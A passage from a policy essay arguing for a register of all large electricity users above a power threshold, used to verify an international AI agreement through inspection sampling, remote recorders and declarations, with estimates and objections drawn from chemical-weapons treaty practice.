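The nearest thing to a use-neutral register may be in China. Its Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use energy worth at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to report on it annually. China's usual conversion is 0.1229 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, so for a site that uses only electricity the threshold is

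10,000,000 kg ÷ 0.1229 kg per kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9,300 kW, or about 9 MW.

In 2012 the government published a list of about 16,000 such companies, many of which mainly burned coal. A Chinese smelter would meet the threshold many times over, and so would the data center that replaced it. Beijing already has a system for collecting the reports, but it would still have to agree to show them to foreigners.

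### How many sites, and how many visits

The United States has no public count of electricity customers by size, but published totals limit how many can be above a given size. The 137 known bitcoin mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, so no more than 34 of them can draw 300 MW or more. The table applies the same reasoning to other groups. The steel figures assume that about 100 arc-furnace mills make 57 million tonnes a year and need as much peak power per tonne as the earlier example mill. The data center figures cover the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalog, most of them American, which have a combined whole-site power of about 20,000 MW.

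| Group | Total capacity | At most, 50 MW or more | At most, 100 MW or more | At most, 300 MW or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines | 10,275 MW | 137 | 102 | 34 |
| Arc-furnace steel mills | About 5,900 MW at peak | 100 | 59 | 19 |
| Data centers in Epoch AI's catalog | About 20,000 MW | 96 | 96 | 66 |
| Working aluminum smelters | Over 1,100 MW | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 337 | 261 | 123 |

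The table leaves out refineries, chemical works, paper mills, chip factories and ordinary data centers. American industry buys about 1,000 TWh a year, an average of 114 GW. That could supply at most 2,280 sites averaging 50 MW, 1,140 averaging 100 MW, or 380 averaging 300 MW. The true numbers must be much lower, because hundreds of thousands of customers share that electricity. Reasonable guesses for planning are 1,000 sites above 50 MW, 400 above 100 MW and 100 above 300 MW.

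Suppose inspectors draw *n* of the *N* registered sites at random each year, and a site they have just visited can come up again. The chance that they visit any particular site within five years is

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)⁵.

| Threshold | Sites (guess) | Visits a year for a 50% chance within five years | Visits a year for a 90% chance | Five-year chance under the chemical treaty's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
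| 50 MW | 1,000 | 130 | 370 | 10% |
| 100 MW | 400 | 52 | 148 | 23% |
| 300 MW | 100 | 13 | 37 | 34% |

The chemical treaty's cap would be far too low. Five years is also a long time in AI, because at the recent growth rate the computing used for frontier training runs would rise more than three-thousandfold in that time. To have a 50% chance of visiting a particular site within one year, inspectors would need to visit half the registered sites, or 200 at the 100 MW threshold.

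Each of the OPCW's 137 visits to ordinary plants took about eight inspector-days. At that rate, 148 visits would take about 1,230 inspector-days, a little over half the OPCW's total for industry inspections in 2024. Looking for a data center should be quicker than checking a chemical plant for traces of nerve agent because, as Scher and colleagues point out, anyone inside a data center can see immediately what it is. The 120 hours' notice also matters less. The racks for a 400 MW site might weigh 3,600 tonnes, and an owner who managed to move them all in five days would still have to explain the pipes, chillers and empty halls.

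Inspectors can check some sites remotely. Hot potrooms and daily alumina trains, for example, are strong evidence that a smelter is making metal. If inspectors could settle 320 of the 400 cases this way, 20 random visits a year among the other 80 would give a 76% chance of reaching any given site within five years. Some random visits should also go to the settled sites, because a government planning a violation would try to get its site into that group. This narrowing is the register's main help with the base-rate problem in the earlier example of 1,000 steady power users, and it is possible because each operator has made a specific claim that inspectors can test.

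A register would also show inspectors where to put fast electrical recorders, which utilities might otherwise install only at known computing loads. AMC Insights (2026), a comparison of treaty inspection clauses published by Uppsala University, found that international agencies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. The IAEA keeps cameras running at declared nuclear facilities. A recorder at each of 400 substations might replace many inspection visits, if recorders can tell AI data centers from heavy industry.

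### Objections

The strongest argument against the register is that its threshold would be too high for some agreements. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A 50 MW site could run about 32,000 H100s, which would reach that limit in under nine hours at full speed, or a little over a day at a third of that speed. By their table, 1,000 H100s would need 12 days, and those chips would draw only about 1.6 MW. A register that went down to 1.6 MW would include many hospitals and supermarket warehouses. A power register therefore suits an agreement that limits very large training runs, while an agreement with a limit as low as theirs would have to depend on tracking chips.

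Companies would object that the register exposes trade secrets. A smelter's yearly electricity use does reveal its output, but the register only needs capacity, and it could give that in ranges, as the chemical treaty does for production. Hawesville's 482 MW is already public. *Article X*, a draft treaty clause published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require the inspection body to protect commercial and state secrets. ERCOT's survey suggests that confidentiality matters to companies, since almost all of them answered it but very few were open to publication.

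Military sites are a harder case because some weapons laboratories and shipyards use a lot of electricity, and governments won't want foreign inspectors walking around them. The chemical treaty handles a similar problem through managed access, which lets a state cover equipment and limit where inspectors go. It also requires a separate yearly report on programs that protect against chemical weapons. The UK submitted its yearly report on April 4, 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. The United States accepted the Additional Protocol only with an exclusion for activities it considers important to national security.

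An AI agreement with the same exclusion would have a serious gap, because a military base is an obvious place for a government to put a secret data center. As a compromise, governments could declare the address and capacity of every military site above the threshold and let inspectors see enough of the electrical and cooling equipment to rule out a large data center. Few bases should need 100 MW, so difficult cases would be rare, but negotiators might still spend years on them.

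A site that generates its own power, as OpenAI plans to do in Texas and Hongqiao's parent group does in Shandong, might never appear on a utility's list of customers. A treaty can cover such sites by basing the threshold on the power a site can consume from any source, including its own generators. Inspectors would then have to check the register against fuel deliveries and generating permits as well as utility records.

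Governments could also lie, as Syria did. It joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared its weapons program, and a team from the OPCW then spent years asking about gaps in the declaration. Inspectors gained better access after the government fell in December 2024. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records a report to the council that inspectors visited at least two locations in 2025 that Syria may have been required to declare. More visits were on hold because of fighting in the region.

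So a false declaration can stand for more than a decade, even when inspectors question it. But Syria's declaration gave inspectors something to question, and its gaps kept the case open. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Failing to declare a 400 MW site could also be defined as a violation, so the accuser would have to prove only that the site exists and uses the power, not what its computers are doing. Satellite images can show both fairly easily because such a site needs high-voltage lines.

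States would probably do much of this checking with their own satellites and intelligence. AMC Insights predicts that countries will still do some of the monitoring of AI power use themselves. In its comparison, all ten clauses that forbid a state from interfering with another's surveillance, and all seven that ban concealment, come from bilateral treaties. An agreement between the United States and China could copy those clauses, but a multilateral agreement would be the first to include them.

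### A register for everyone or only for data centers

A register limited to data centers would be shorter and easier to negotiate, and the European database and the American bill are examples of what it could contain. The table compares a data-center register with one covering all electricity users above the same power threshold.

| Situation | Data centers only | Use-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Honest owner converts a smelter | New entry, possibly months before opening | Stated use changes |
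| Dishonest owner converts a smelter | No entry | Entry remains, with a false use |
| Bitcoin mine switches to AI | New entry, unless mines already count as data centers | Stated use changes |
| Closed smelter keeps a live connection | No entry | Entry, if the rule counts capacity |
| American sites above 100 MW | Perhaps 100 to 200 | Perhaps 400 |
| Proof that an owner broke the rule | The site contains a data center | The site exists and is missing, or its stated use is false |

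The shorter register is probably enough for domestic planning, because most companies obey reporting rules and regulators can question utilities directly. It works less well between rival governments, because it relies on the suspected government to admit that a building is a data center before anyone has a reason to look at it.

The extra work created by the longer register falls mostly on industries unrelated to AI. At the 100 MW threshold, a few hundred American plants might have to file a short form each year, and some of them might also have a one-day visit every few years. Chemical companies have accepted a similar burden since the 1990s, although they likewise objected that most of them had never made weapons.
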